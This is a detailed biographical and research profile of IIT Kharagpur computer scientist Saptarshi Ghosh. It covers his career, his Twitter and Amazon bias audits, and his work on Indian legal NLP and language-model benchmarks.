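# Saptarshi Ghosh: career and research in social computing, algorithmic fairness and legal AI

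## Career, collaborators and changes of subject

Saptarshi Ghosh is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur, in West Bengal, and has been an associate professor there since April 2023. Ghosh began publishing measurements of Twitter around 2010. The largest group of Ghosh's recent papers is about software that processes legal documents, mainly Indian ones, and smaller groups cover bias in online marketplaces and the energy that AI models consume. IIT Kharagpur lists Ghosh's current research interests as legal analytics, AI and sustainability, and algorithmic bias and fairness.

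Social computing is the study of how people behave on online platforms and how the platforms' software shapes that behaviour. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat groups of people or firms unequally, and how to correct any unequal treatment. Legal natural language processing (NLP) is the automatic handling of human language in judgments, statutes and legal questions. Much of it now relies on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and can generate text in reply to an instruction. Researchers compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers.

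The computer science bibliography dblp uses numbers to distinguish six researchers named Saptarshi Ghosh, and lists the one at Kharagpur as *Saptarshi Ghosh 0001*. In February 2026 it also had a page of papers under the name that it had not yet matched to anyone. The page included three papers by the Kharagpur Ghosh, one of them on handwritten legal documents, along with namesakes' work on mobile networks and the fermentation of black tea. An automatic count under the name can therefore miss some of his papers and include other people's.

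### Education and posts

Ghosh received a Bachelor of Engineering in 2005 from the Bengal Engineering and Science University in Shibpur, near Kolkata (now the Indian Institute of Engineering Science and Technology, or IIEST, Shibpur), and a Master of Technology from IIT Kharagpur in 2007. Ghosh ranked first in the university for the bachelor's degree and first in the department for the master's, according to IIEST Shibpur's staff page, *Saptarshi Ghosh*.

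In June 2007 Ghosh returned to Shibpur to teach, first as a lecturer and then as an assistant professor, and held that job until January 2017. Ghosh did both a doctorate and a postdoctoral fellowship while holding the job. The PhD, awarded by IIT Kharagpur in 2013, was supervised by the network scientist Niloy Ganguly, and the thesis was titled "Online Social Networks - Evolution and Search".

From June 2014 to September 2015, Ghosh was a postdoctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Germany, with Krishna Gummadi as mentor. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which pays for researchers from abroad to work in Germany, funded the stay. The foundation dates its sponsorship from 1 October 2014, some months after the start date Ghosh gives.

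Ghosh joined IIT Kharagpur as an assistant professor in January 2017. IIEST Shibpur describes the move as "on lien", which in Indian public employment means that someone can take a new post while keeping a claim on the old one.

### When the subjects changed

Ghosh's career has been more complicated than a move from research on Twitter to research on law. His 121 listed conference and journal papers, published between 2008 and March 2026, are sorted below by main subject, with each paper counted once.

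| Main subject | 2008–2016 | 2017–2020 | 2021–2023 | 2024–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, online news and disasters | 23 | 23 | 3 | 6 |
| Law | 0 | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Fairness, bias and audits | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Energy use | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Other | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| All papers | 28 | 37 | 24 | 32 |

Some papers could fit in two rows. For example, a 2025 study of public reactions to Supreme Court judgments counts here as law. Moving a few such papers to their other row would not change the pattern.

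Until 2020, Ghosh worked on law in addition to social media, then moved towards law. Legal papers first appeared in November 2017, and the social media work was at its busiest over the next three years, with as many papers in four years as in the previous nine. In 2021–2023, social media papers dropped from almost six a year to one, while legal papers rose from fewer than two a year to four. Social media papers have since increased a little, but there are still about twice as many on law.

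Ghosh's research subjects changed along with those of his doctoral students. The first two PhD theses he supervised to completion, in 2019 and 2021, were about social media, and four of the next seven were about law. His legal research started with Arpan Mandal, a student at Shibpur, whose 2017 papers were about measuring the similarity of court cases and extracting catchphrases, the short phrases that indicate what a case is about.

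Ghosh's work on fairness grew out of his Twitter research. The two earliest papers, both from 2017, were still about Twitter. One examined political bias in search results, and the other examined which demographic groups decide what becomes a trending topic. A short 2016 paper had "biases" in its title, but it was about which news topics spread on social media, not how a system treats groups. From 2019, the fairness research moved on to recommendation systems and then to Amazon.

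The continuing social media research has also changed. The early papers were mostly about how Twitter worked, including its spammers and experts. Those since 2022 use posts to study other subjects, such as opinions on COVID-19 vaccines or complaints about public transport in Indian cities. The disaster papers come between the two. They grew partly out of a government-funded project at IIEST Shibpur, on which Ghosh was a consultant, that used improvised wireless networks to manage resources after disasters.

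Ghosh's newest subject is energy use. A 2021 paper dealt with summarising text on mobile phones without draining their batteries, and studies of the energy used by LLMs began in 2025. He had earlier published on the structure, delays and accidents of Indian Railways, between 2011 and 2013, and one of his current doctoral students, Koyena Chowdhury, is now working on transport, including a method for predicting train delays.

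### Collaborators

Ghosh was first author of nine of the 121 papers, none of them published after 2013. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work, and supervisors tend to be listed later. Nearly all of his work on fairness and law was therefore done in groups, and it matters who his collaborators were.

Ghosh's most frequent co-author is his former adviser, Ganguly, with 36 joint papers from 2011 to 2026. According to IIT Kharagpur's *Short Bio of Niloy Ganguly*, Ganguly built services based on physicists' theories of complex networks, with results including the identification of experts on Twitter, tools for disasters and the analysis of Indian Railways. Ghosh co-authored papers on all three subjects. Their more recent papers cover vaccine opinions, financial documents and the energy use of LLMs.

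Ghosh has written 25 papers with Gummadi, the first in 2012, two years before the fellowship began. The early papers dealt with spam and expertise on Twitter. The later ones studied bias in search and trends and, from 2021, Amazon. After the stay in Germany, Ghosh received a grant for repeat visits to MPI-SWS and, in 2021, a Max Planck Partner Group, which a former guest of a Max Planck institute leads at home in partnership with the institute. Ghosh's group works on algorithmic bias and fairness.

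Ghosh did most of his marketplace research with two colleagues at Kharagpur, Animesh Mukherjee and Abhijnan Chakraborty. Mukherjee first worked with him in 2011, on the railway network, and joined him again in 2019 to audit recommendation systems, which means testing them from outside by collecting and comparing what they show. They jointly supervised Abhisek Dash, whose 2023 thesis was about bias and fairness on e-commerce platforms. Chakraborty and Ghosh have published together since 2012, first on the tags that users attach to web content, then on online news and Twitter trends, and later on Amazon and fair summaries. Chakraborty names Ganguly and Gummadi as his joint doctoral supervisors in *Abhijnan Chakraborty*, so the fairness researchers had largely worked together before they took up the subject. Chakraborty now heads a separate Max Planck Partner Group, on responsible AI.

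Saptarshi Ghosh's main collaborator on legal research is Kripabandhu Ghosh, of the Indian Institute of Science Education and Research (IISER) Kolkata, who appears on 29 of the papers, more than anyone except Ganguly. According to IISER Kolkata's page *Kripabandhu Ghosh*, he has a background in information retrieval, the science behind search engines, and received his doctorate from the Indian Statistical Institute in 2016. The two began publishing together in 2017, on both disaster tweets and court cases, and later worked on fairness in summaries. Pawan Goyal, a Kharagpur colleague, worked with Saptarshi Ghosh on disaster tweets in 2015 and joined the legal work in 2020. Most of their legal papers together are about statute identification, which means finding the sections of law that apply to a described set of facts.

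Two doctoral students did much of this work. Paheli Bhattacharya worked on summarising judgments, measuring the similarity between cases, and labelling each sentence of a judgment by its rhetorical role, such as fact, argument or ruling. Bhattacharya finished in 2022 with the thesis "Text and Graph Processing Methods for Assisting Legal Practitioners". Shounak Paul, whom Goyal co-supervised, concentrated on statute identification and language models for Indian law. Paul completed the PhD in March 2026 and went to MPI-SWS as a postdoc.

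The group also won its best-known prizes for their papers. Bhattacharya, Paul and their co-authors won the best paper award at JURIX 2019, a European conference on legal knowledge systems, for their work on rhetorical roles. A summarisation paper led by Bhattacharya won best student paper at the 2021 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law. According to AILaw-Lab, the legal AI group at Kharagpur, a statute identification paper by Paul, Goyal and Ghosh later won a departmental award as one of the two best papers of 2022–23.

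### Building an Indian field of AI and law

Besides writing papers, Ghosh spent a good deal of time organising, starting at the Forum for Information Retrieval Evaluation (FIRE), an annual Indian meeting that runs shared tasks. In a shared task, the organisers give every team the same data and problem, then score the answers. Saptarshi Ghosh and Kripabandhu Ghosh ran a task on disaster tweets in 2016 and added one on legal documents in 2017. A task on AI for legal assistance followed in 2019, 2020 and 2021. A shared task is an easy way to start a field, since it leaves behind a dataset and teams that have tried the problem.

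The Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Law (SAIL), by contrast, was meant to bring computer scientists and lawyers together, at first online. The 2021 edition had fifteen speakers from eight countries and more than 700 registered participants, according to TCG CREST (2021), a research institute that co-sponsored it. Registration for a free-standing online event is a weak measure of engagement, but the figure suggests an audience well beyond the handful of research groups involved. By 2022 the organisers included legal scholars from the West Bengal National University of Juridical Sciences, a law school in Kolkata. Ghosh was general chair of the third edition, held in February 2023 at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad. That edition added a track for peer-reviewed papers.

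In May 2025 Ghosh spoke about AI models for the Indian judiciary at a workshop for High Court justices at the National Judicial Academy in Bhopal. That December, Ghosh, Goyal, Paul and others held the first JUST-NLP workshop, on language processing "for empowering justice", alongside a large computational linguistics conference in Mumbai.

The link with the Kolkata law school led to a book, Routledge's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Evidence*, published in July 2026. Saptarshi Ghosh and Kripabandhu Ghosh edited it with two of the school's professors, Sarfaraz Ahmed Khan and Lovely Dasgupta. It has an introduction by Dasgupta and 21 chapters, on topics that include facial recognition in policing, AI reconstructions of crime scenes and the discretion of judges. Saptarshi Ghosh wrote none of the chapters, so the book is better evidence of Ghosh's interests as an editor than of Ghosh's opinions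 on AI in court.

### Editorial offices, honours and funding

Ghosh became section editor for legal information retrieval at *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, a Springer journal, in 2022, and later co-edited its special issue on LLMs. In 2026 AILaw-Lab announced Ghosh's appointment as one of the journal's several Editors-in-Chief. Ghosh's Routledge author biography gives the same title. Neither source is independent of Ghosh, who belongs to the lab and would normally have supplied the biography. Springer's *Editors* page listed Ghosh as a section editor in May 2024, which is consistent with a later promotion but does not confirm it. Ghosh also published eight papers in the journal between 2021 and 2025.

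The West Bengal Academy of Science and Technology elected Ghosh a fellow on 3 December 2025. The fellowship took effect on 1 January 2026, according to WAST (2025). Ghosh was one of six new fellows in electrical and computational engineering. The Humboldt Foundation also lists a Young Engineers Award from the Institution of Engineers (India) in 2018, a fellowship from the same institution in 2024, and a faculty excellence award from IIT Kharagpur in 2025.

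Companies fund five of the six current projects that IIT Kharagpur lists with Ghosh as principal investigator. The consulting firm Accenture funds two, both on making AI models more sustainable. The accounting firm EY funds one on how far users can trust answers about Indian tax law from closed LLMs, whose makers keep their inner workings private. AIFA Labs funds a project on LLMs for social good, and MMI Online funds one on predicting misleading data. The institute itself funds the sixth, on responsible AI for decentralised platforms.

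Public and non-profit funding is more visible in the projects where Ghosh is co-investigator. The HCi Foundation and the technology hub at IIT Mandi fund an LLM for legal assistance. The Indo-German Science and Technology Centre funds RESONANCE, a platform to help small and medium-sized firms use fair AI that protects privacy. In 2024 another hub, at IIT Kharagpur, approved funding for NyayKosh, a collection of multilingual resources for legal analytics.

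## Observing Twitter and Amazon from outside

Twitter and Amazon keep their ranking software private, so Ghosh and his colleagues studied both from outside. They collected data from Twitter through the feeds it offered to programmers, and from Amazon with software that loaded its pages one after another. They also needed a baseline to judge whether a pattern was biased. For trending topics this was the makeup of Twitter's users, for search results it was all the tweets that matched the search, and for Amazon's adverts it was the recommendations based on shoppers' browsing. Much of the argument over such studies is about whether the baseline is fair.

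### Twitter as it was

The Twitter results describe the site between 2009 and 2016 and would now be hard to repeat. One of the group's public tools no longer works because of changes to Twitter's data service since 2023, including limits on free data collection, according to the tool's MPI-SWS page, *Cognos Whom-To-Follow*.

One of the early studies, *Understanding and Combating Link Farming in the Twitter Social Network* (Ghosh, Viswanath and colleagues, 2012), examined link farming, in which users exchange follows with strangers to look influential. The researchers started from a 2009 copy of the whole network, with almost 55 million accounts. They identified as spammers 41,352 accounts that had posted at least one blacklisted link and that Twitter had since suspended. About 100,000 accounts, including Barack Obama's campaign account, supplied 60% of the spammers' follower links. Most of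 these accounts seemed to belong to real, popular users who followed back almost anyone. The researchers had expected the spammers' followers to be fake accounts or ordinary users with few followers.

The researchers also tried this themselves by opening an account, posting two tweets and following 500 of those 100,000 users. Within three days 65 had followed back, enough to put the new account in the top 9% of Twitter by PageRank, a measure of influence based on links. They proposed lowering the rank of anyone who followed known spammers. Starting from 600 known spammers, this method moved 94% of all 41,352 spammers into the bottom tenth of the ranking.

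*Cognos* (Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues, 2012) used Twitter to find experts on a topic. Twitter let users sort accounts into named lists, such as "tennis players", and someone whom many people put on tennis lists probably knows about tennis. Cognos took the nouns and adjectives from the names and descriptions of 88 million lists, covering 1.3 million accounts. It then ranked each account by how well the words from its lists matched a search and by how many lists it was on.

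Volunteers compared Cognos's results with those of Twitter's own expert search, without knowing which was which. Of the 27 searches that came up at least twice, they preferred Cognos for 12 and Twitter for 11, with 4 ties. The two systems were about even on this small sample, although Cognos used only one source of information. Cognos did badly on the names of celebrities and organisations, which people rarely put in the titles of lists.

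During disasters, useful reports on Twitter were mixed in with hundreds of thousands of tweets of sympathy and opinion. *Extracting Situational Information from Microblogs during Disaster Events*, published by Rudra, Ghosh and colleagues in 2015, presents one program that picks out the text about the situation and another that summarises it. General-purpose summarisers were poorly suited to this task because a single tweet often held both news and opinion, and figures such as death tolls changed quickly.

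The study of trending topics was closer to an audit. A topic trends when posts about it suddenly increase, so the people who post early help decide what everyone else sees. In *Who Makes Trends?*, Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues (2017) compared these early posters with American Twitter users in general. They collected more than 340 million tweets from July to September 2016 and used face recognition software to estimate the gender, race and age of 1.7 million users from their profile pictures. They kept the 1,430 trending hashtags that had at least 100 early posters with these estimates.

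For 88.25% of those hashtags, the early posters differed significantly from Twitter's overall user base on gender, race and age combined. Middle-aged black women were the most under-represented group. Once a topic was trending, the people posting about it were more representative of Twitter's users.

Chance can't explain a figure that high, since the test would flag only about 5% of hashtags if there were no real differences. Errors in the face recognition are a bigger concern. On 100 pictures that volunteers also labelled, the software got gender right 88% of the time, race 79% and age group 68%. It labelled both the early posters and the baseline, so its errors are less likely to explain the overall finding, but the results for small groups that combine all three traits are less reliable.

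### Separating a ranking from its input

Twitter search results can lean towards one party because the ranking favours that party or because most of the people tweeting about the subject do. *Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to measure these two causes separately.

They first gave every tweet a score from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic). A tweet's score was really its author's, and came from comparing the topics of the accounts the author followed with the interests of known Democrats and Republicans. Three calculations followed:

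- Input bias is the average score of all the tweets that match the search.
- Output bias gives more weight to the top of the page. It takes the score of the first result, the average of the first two, the average of the first three and so on, and then averages all of those averages.
- Ranking bias is output bias minus input bias.

As an invented example, suppose three tweets match a search and score −0.6, +0.6 and +0.9. The input bias is their average, +0.3. If the site shows them in that order, the running averages are −0.6, 0 and +0.3, and the output bias is the average of those, −0.1. The ranking bias is −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4, and the user sees a page that leans slightly Republican, although the tweets lean Democratic overall. In the reverse order, the output bias would be +0.65 and the ranking bias +0.35. Shuffling the tweets at random would give a ranking bias of zero on average.

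The study covered 25 searches for presidential candidates and debates during one week of December 2015. Every ten minutes, the researchers saved the first 20 results for each search without logging in, so that personal settings would not affect the results. For the input, they collected more than 8.2 million matching tweets. Ranking bias therefore included which tweets reached the first page as well as their order.

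| Search | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.40 | −0.31 |
| Average of 3 Democrats | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Average of 14 Republicans | 0.07 | −0.18 | −0.11 |

On average, the ranking moved the results towards the candidate's own party, and for Republican candidates this changed which way the page leaned. Clinton's results also moved towards her party, but Trump's moved away from his. People who tweeted about him leaned Democratic, and the ranking increased that lean. The direction of the shift also depended on how the query was worded. The ranking moved results for "republican debate" by 0.26 towards the Democrats and results for "rep debate" by 0.09 towards the Republicans.

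These biases could arise without any political preference at Twitter. When Kulshrestha and colleagues sorted the same tweets by number of retweets alone, they got similar biases, including −0.46 for Bush. A candidate's supporters may have written the tweets that spread furthest, and a ranking that rewards popularity would then favour those tweets.

The scores also reflect who wrote a tweet more than what it said. The method identified the party of 92% of US senators and 86% of ordinary users who had declared their politics. But when paid workers judged the content of the tweets, their answers agreed well with the author's score only for strongly partisan tweets and had little or no connection to it for mild ones.

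### The 2021 audit of Amazon

Amazon runs a marketplace for other companies' products and also sells its own private label products there, under brands such as AmazonBasics. In *When the Umpire is also a Player*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) tested whether the adverts on Amazon's Indian site favoured those brands. They compared two lists on product pages. The first, "customers who viewed this item also viewed", came from shoppers' browsing, and the researchers called it organic. The second showed sponsored products related to the item.

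Their software started from one product, saved its recommendations, visited each recommended product and continued until it found nothing new. It found 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries. The researchers chose these two categories because they were narrow enough to capture most of the competing products and Amazon was already a major producer in both. About 1.5% of the backpacks and 0.3% of the batteries were Amazon's own.

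They then treated the recommendations as a directed network, with an arrow from product A to product B if A's page recommends B. Each category had an organic and a sponsored network of the same products. All four of the study's measures compare Amazon's position in the two networks.

Promotion bias is based on the number of other pages that recommend a product. Amazon batteries averaged 46 organic recommendations and 520 sponsored ones, while other brands' batteries averaged 11 organic and 9 sponsored. Amazon backpacks averaged 45 organic and 164 sponsored, compared with 34 and 52 for other brands. At least 94% of Amazon's products had some sponsored recommendations, while more than half of the other brands' products had none.

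To measure ranking bias, the researchers sorted the products by number of arrows and checked, at points down the list, whether Amazon's share matched its share of all products. The score runs from 0 for an even mix to 1 for the most uneven, and departures near the top count for more. The sponsored network's score was 7.8 times the organic network's for batteries and 7.6 times for backpacks. The paper gives only these ratios, which can look large even when both scores are tiny. Over 80% of Amazon's products ranked higher in the sponsored network than in the organic one.

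The third measure, core representation, reflects how well connected a product's neighbours are. A *k*-core is the largest part of a network in which every product has at least *k* links to others in the same part. As *k* rises, poorly connected products drop out until only the innermost core remains. A shopper who clicks from one recommendation to the next is likely to pass through this core often.

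| Amazon's products | Batteries, organic | Batteries, sponsored | Backpacks, organic | Backpacks, sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the innermost core | 17.65% | 17.65% | 0% | 12% |
| In the inner half of core levels | 65% | 94% | 57% | 67% |

Amazon's batteries were closer overall to the innermost core in the sponsored network than in the organic one, but they were no more common within it. Only about 17 Amazon batteries were in the dataset (0.3% of it), so 17.65% represents just 3 batteries.

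Exposure bias estimates how much attention each product would get. The researchers simulated a shopper who usually clicks on a recommendation, preferring those near the start of the list, and 15% of the time jumps to another product, more often a popular one. A product's exposure is its share of all the visits. If *E*ₛ(*i*) and *E*ₒ(*i*) are the exposure of product *i* in the sponsored and organic networks, the exposure bias is

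Σ *E*ₛ(*i*) log(*E*ₛ(*i*) / *E*ₒ(*i*)),

added up over all the products. It is zero when the two networks give every product the same exposure. It came to 2.19 for batteries and 1.27 for backpacks.

This number alone shows that adverts moved attention around, not that Amazon gained. About 76% of batteries and 68% of backpacks received less than four-fifths of their organic exposure, but that is expected when most products have no adverts. The evidence about Amazon comes from the brand totals. Its exposure among batteries rose by 160%, to nearly a quarter of the sponsored total, and it overtook Duracell as the most visible brand, even though Duracell's own exposure rose by 43%. Amazon also gained among backpacks, but only to about 5.5% of the total.

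Differences in ratings and popularity don't explain why Amazon's products received more adverts. Dash and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted a product's recommendations from its rating, its number of ratings, details of the seller and whether it was Amazon's own. With the other factors held equal, the estimates work out to about 2.6 times as many organic recommendations for an Amazon battery as for a rival, and about 15 times as many sponsored ones. An Amazon backpack had slightly fewer organic recommendations than a comparable rival but about twice as many sponsored ones. The model did not include price or advertising bids.

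### How far the Amazon evidence goes

The comparison assumes that organic recommendations are an unbiased record of what shoppers want, which is doubtful because Amazon's search results and adverts influence which products shoppers view. Dash and colleagues point out that adverts can also affect later organic recommendations, which draw on clicks and sales. If earlier promotion had raised Amazon's products in the organic lists, the audit would understate the total advantage. This may matter for batteries, where Amazon was well ahead even in the organic network.

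These measures could also overstate favouritism. Adverts are supposed to differ from organic results, and any company that advertises heavily would look favoured. A stronger test would compare Amazon with rivals that spent as much on adverts, but outsiders can't see the bids, so they can't tell whether Amazon's brands won their places in an auction or got them for free.

The data came from one crawl, through one Prime account and one internet address. Using the same account for both lists sensibly kept differences between users out of the comparison. But the data don't show whether people without Prime saw the same thing, or whether the result would have held a month later. The paper's significance tests cover variation between products, so they can't answer either question. Two categories in which Amazon was already strong are also a poor guide to the rest of the site.

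Amazon had already described its policy to the US Congress in 2019, in answers that the paper quotes. It said it allocated space in its store based on a variety of factors, "centered on what customers will find most helpful", and gave up advertising fees when it chose not to sell a space to other companies. These answers fit the audit's findings quite well. Amazon did not deny giving space to its own brands, and said the decision was its own.

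The disagreement is over whether this helps customers. The audit offers only indirect evidence, mainly that shoppers' own browsing did not favour Amazon's backpacks. The researchers accept that promoting private label products is legal, but they object that Amazon can see rivals' bids, reserve space for itself and tell nobody. The audit is therefore a good argument for disclosure, but weaker evidence that Amazon rigged its advertising auctions.

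### Later audits and the regulators

The same researchers then tested other ways Amazon chooses for its customers. *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (2022) was about shopping by smart speaker, where the customer usually hears about one product instead of seeing a page of them. They compared Alexa's choices with Amazon's desktop search results, a baseline that is harder for Amazon to reject because Amazon produced it. In about 68% of 1,000 searches, the desktop results ranked at least one other product above Alexa's choice.

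Two papers from 2024 addressed the complaint about studying a single country. *Sponsored is the New Organic* simulated 4,800 searches on Amazon's sites in four countries. Products ranked below 100th in the organic results sometimes appeared as adverts above the first organic result. The products in the top adverts were mostly more expensive and of poorer quality than those in the top organic results.

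The other paper covered "related sellers" in India, the United States, Germany and France, meaning sellers that use Amazon's own services, such as storage and delivery. The researchers found that Amazon didn't calculate performance figures the same way for all sellers, which could make related sellers look better. When they showed people corrected figures, the preference for related sellers fell by almost half. This is stronger evidence than a crawl can provide, because the researchers changed the figures and measured the effect.

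Also in 2024, the group joined two legal scholars, Jens Frankenreiter and Stefan Bechtold, to write *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing*, which discussed how regulators could use such tests to monitor digital markets on a large scale. Regulators can also demand internal records, including the advertising bids that the 2021 audit lacked.

Official action against Amazon has so far mostly addressed similar but separate questions. In December 2022 the European Commission accepted binding promises from Amazon on its use of sellers' data and its choice of default seller, without ruling on whether the company had broken the law. In India, the competition authority's investigators concluded in 2024 that Amazon had favoured selected sellers, a finding closer to the subject of the related sellers paper than to that of the private label audit.

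The closest official counterpart to the 2021 audit is the lawsuit that the US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states filed against Amazon in September 2023. They accuse the company of biasing search results towards its own products and replacing relevant results with adverts. Amazon denies breaking the law, and the court scheduled the trial for February 2027.

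## Experiments on Indian legal text and on the energy use of language models

Ghosh and his colleagues' experiments on legal text have an answer key, unlike the audits of Twitter and Amazon. Legal experts label the documents by hand, or the researchers take the answers from existing records, such as the laws that a court cited in its judgment. The researchers then train a model on some of the documents, or give an LLM written instructions, and score its answers on documents it has not seen. The scores are only as reliable as the answer keys, which vary a good deal in quality.

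Suppose courts cited the section on theft in 10 test cases, and a program picks that section for 8 cases, 6 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its picks that are right, is 6/8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the right answers that it finds, is 6/10, or 60%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), giving 67%.

If courts also cited the section on arson in 2 cases and the program never picks it, its F1 for that section is zero. Macro-F1 is the average of the sections' F1 scores, here 33%, so a rare law counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 is calculated from the pooled picks and citations for all sections. The program has 6 right answers from 8 picks and 12 citations, which gives 60%. A system that does well only on common laws will have a much higher micro-F1 than macro-F1.

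### Labelling the sentences of a judgment

Indian judgments are long and often mix the facts with the arguments and the court's reasoning. In *Identification of Rhetorical Roles of Sentences in Indian Legal Judgments*, Bhattacharya, Paul and colleagues (2019) tried to label every sentence by its role. Three senior law students first labelled 50 Supreme Court judgments from five fields of law, about 9,400 sentences, using seven roles: facts, the ruling of a lower court, arguments, statutes, precedents (earlier cases), the reasons for the decision, and the final ruling.

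The researchers compared the students in pairs, treating one student's labels as the key for the other's. The average F-score was between 80% and 90% for every role. Some mismatches were only about where a sentence ended, such as whether to include the full stop. The final key used the label that most students chose.

Both neural models turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then process the judgment forwards and backwards, so that the sentences before and after a given sentence affect its label. The second model also learns which labels tend to follow each other. In each of five rounds, the researchers trained the models on 40 judgments and tested them on the other 10. The first model had a macro-F1 of 79.7% and the second 82.1%, compared with 43.5% for the best older method, which relied on hand-picked features such as stock phrases.

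Most of that gain came from first training the sentence representations on the unlabelled text of about 53,000 other Supreme Court judgments. Without this step, the two models scored 52.4% and 57.8%.

The better model scored 92% on the reasons for the decision but only 59% on arguments. Only 9% of the sentences were arguments, and this shortage of examples is a more likely explanation for the low score than subjective labelling. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute such errors partly to subjectivity, since the students confused some of the same pairs of labels, but their figures support this only weakly. The model labelled 265 of 845 argument sentences as facts. In the pair of students who agreed least, one labelled as facts just 17 of the 856 sentences that the other had labelled as arguments.

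Ghosh described a much larger aim in January 2020, after the paper had won its prize. The team wanted to build an AI system that could give "guidance to the common man about which laws are being violated", according to OrissaPOST's *IIT Kharagpur develops AI-aided method to automate reading court judgments* (2020). It would also advise on whether a case was worth taking to court, to keep legal costs down.

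### From facts to statutes

The first part of that aim is statute identification. In *LeSICiN*, Paul, Goyal and Ghosh (2021) built a dataset for this task from 66,090 criminal cases in the Supreme Court and six High Courts. They used the rhetorical-role model to extract the facts of each case, and treated the sections of the Indian Penal Code that the court had cited as the right answers. They kept only the 100 most cited of the Code's more than 500 sections. India replaced the Code in July 2024, so its section numbers now apply only to older offences.

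Earlier systems worked from the text alone. LeSICiN adds a network in which each case links to the sections it cites, and each section links to its topic and chapter in the Code. Sections that courts often cite together are therefore close in the network, even if their wording differs. The difficulty is that a new case has no links yet, because its citations are what the system has to predict.

To get round this, the researchers trained the model to produce two descriptions of every case and section, one from the text and one from the network, and to make the two match. For a new case, the model can produce only the text description, which it compares with both descriptions of each section, giving the network description three times the weight. It then picks every section with a combined score of at least 0.65.

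LeSICiN had a macro-F1 of 28.45%, compared with 23.86% for the next best system. LeSICiN's score dropped to 25.18% when the researchers replaced the part that processes the network with a much simpler one. Its advantage over other systems came from the 50 most cited sections. On the other 50, it was not significantly better than its closest competitor.

"We are trying to simulate the way a lawyer thinks," Ghosh said of this approach in Shaastra's *Courting AI, legally!* (2022), and pointed out that cases form a network because they cite each other. The comparison is loose, because lawyers rely on similar past cases but also check whether the facts meet each condition of an offence, which LeSICiN does not do.

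### A language model for Indian law

BERT is a language model from 2018 that turns text into numbers for other programs to use. In *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain*, Paul, Mandal, Goyal and Ghosh (2022) adapted it to Indian law. They took LegalBERT, which other researchers had trained on European, British and American legal text, and trained it further on about 5.4 million Indian documents, mainly court cases from 1950 to 2019. The model had to fill in missing words and decide whether one passage followed another. The training took about 20 days on a single graphics processor and produced InLegalBERT.

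The researchers then trained each model further on three Indian tasks. The scores are macro-F1, in per cent.

| Task | BERT | LegalBERT | CaseLawBERT | InLegalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying statutes (LeSICiN's data) | 59.11 | 63.89 | 64.53 | 64.58 |
| Labelling rhetorical roles | 64.41 | 67.32 | 68.03 | 68.98 |
| Predicting Supreme Court decisions | 71.14 | 78.21 | 82.38 | 83.09 |

InLegalBERT scored about 5 to 12 points higher than general BERT, so training on legal English helped a lot. It also improved on LegalBERT, most clearly at predicting whether the court would accept an appeal. But it scored less than one point higher than CaseLawBERT, whose legal training was entirely American, so Indian text added little to what the best foreign model could already do.

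The first row also casts doubt on LeSICiN. InLegalBERT more than doubled LeSICiN's score without using the citation network, and even general BERT reached 59%. In the LeSICiN paper, a BERT system with much the same structure had scored only 7.91%. The researchers attributed this to its ignoring the text of the laws, but the later system ignored that text too. Paul and Goyal credit the improvement to this kind of pre-training and to better settings, such as different learning rates for different layers. The earlier BERT system was probably badly tuned, and it is no longer clear that the citation network adds anything to a good text model. The dataset was still in use in 2025, when *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* tested newer methods on it.

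In labelling rhetorical roles, InLegalBERT scored 69%, well below the 2019 model's 82%. The researchers suspect that 50 judgments are too few to fine-tune a model of this type.

AILaw-Lab announced in 2025 that InLegalBERT had reached 1.75 million downloads. In August 2026 the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, law-ai's *InLegalBERT*, showed 45,702 downloads for the previous month. The site counts every request for certain files, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, so a single program can add to the total every day, and the figures don't measure the number of users. They are good evidence that software still loads the model regularly, but not that any court or law firm relies on it.

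### Finding precedents and statutes together

Indian lawyers need earlier cases as well as statutes. IL-TUR, a 2024 benchmark of various Indian legal tasks that the Kharagpur group built with Ashutosh Modi of IIT Kanpur and others, includes the task of finding the cases that a judgment cites. Exploration Lab's *Prior Case Retrieval (PCR)* describes the collection of 7,070 documents used for this task. Researchers still had to use separate datasets to study precedents and statutes.

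In *IL-PCSR*, Paul, Ghumare and colleagues (2025) combined the two in one test, using 6,271 judgments as queries to search 936 statutes and 3,183 earlier cases. They hid the citations in each query and had the systems rank the statutes and cases by relevance. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words or phrases they share with the query, giving more weight to rare ones. The neural models are meant to compare meanings instead. The table shows the best macro-F1 for each type of system, in per cent, counting only the top of each ranking.

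| Method | Statutes | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 18.59 | 33.29 |
| Neural model | 32.85 | 24.67 |
| Both combined | 39.44 | 38.77 |
| Combined, then GPT-4.1 | 45.29 | 41.54 |
| The same, with results shared between tasks | 46.11 | 43.31 |

Word matching was better for precedents and worse for statutes, probably because statutes are short and abstract, while judgments use language similar to one another's.

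For the last two rows, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reviewed the combined system's top 20 statutes and top 10 precedents and moved those it classified as relevant to the front. In the second round, its input for choosing statutes also included the laws cited in the precedents it had accepted, and its input for choosing precedents also included the statutes it had picked for the query and those cited in each candidate precedent.

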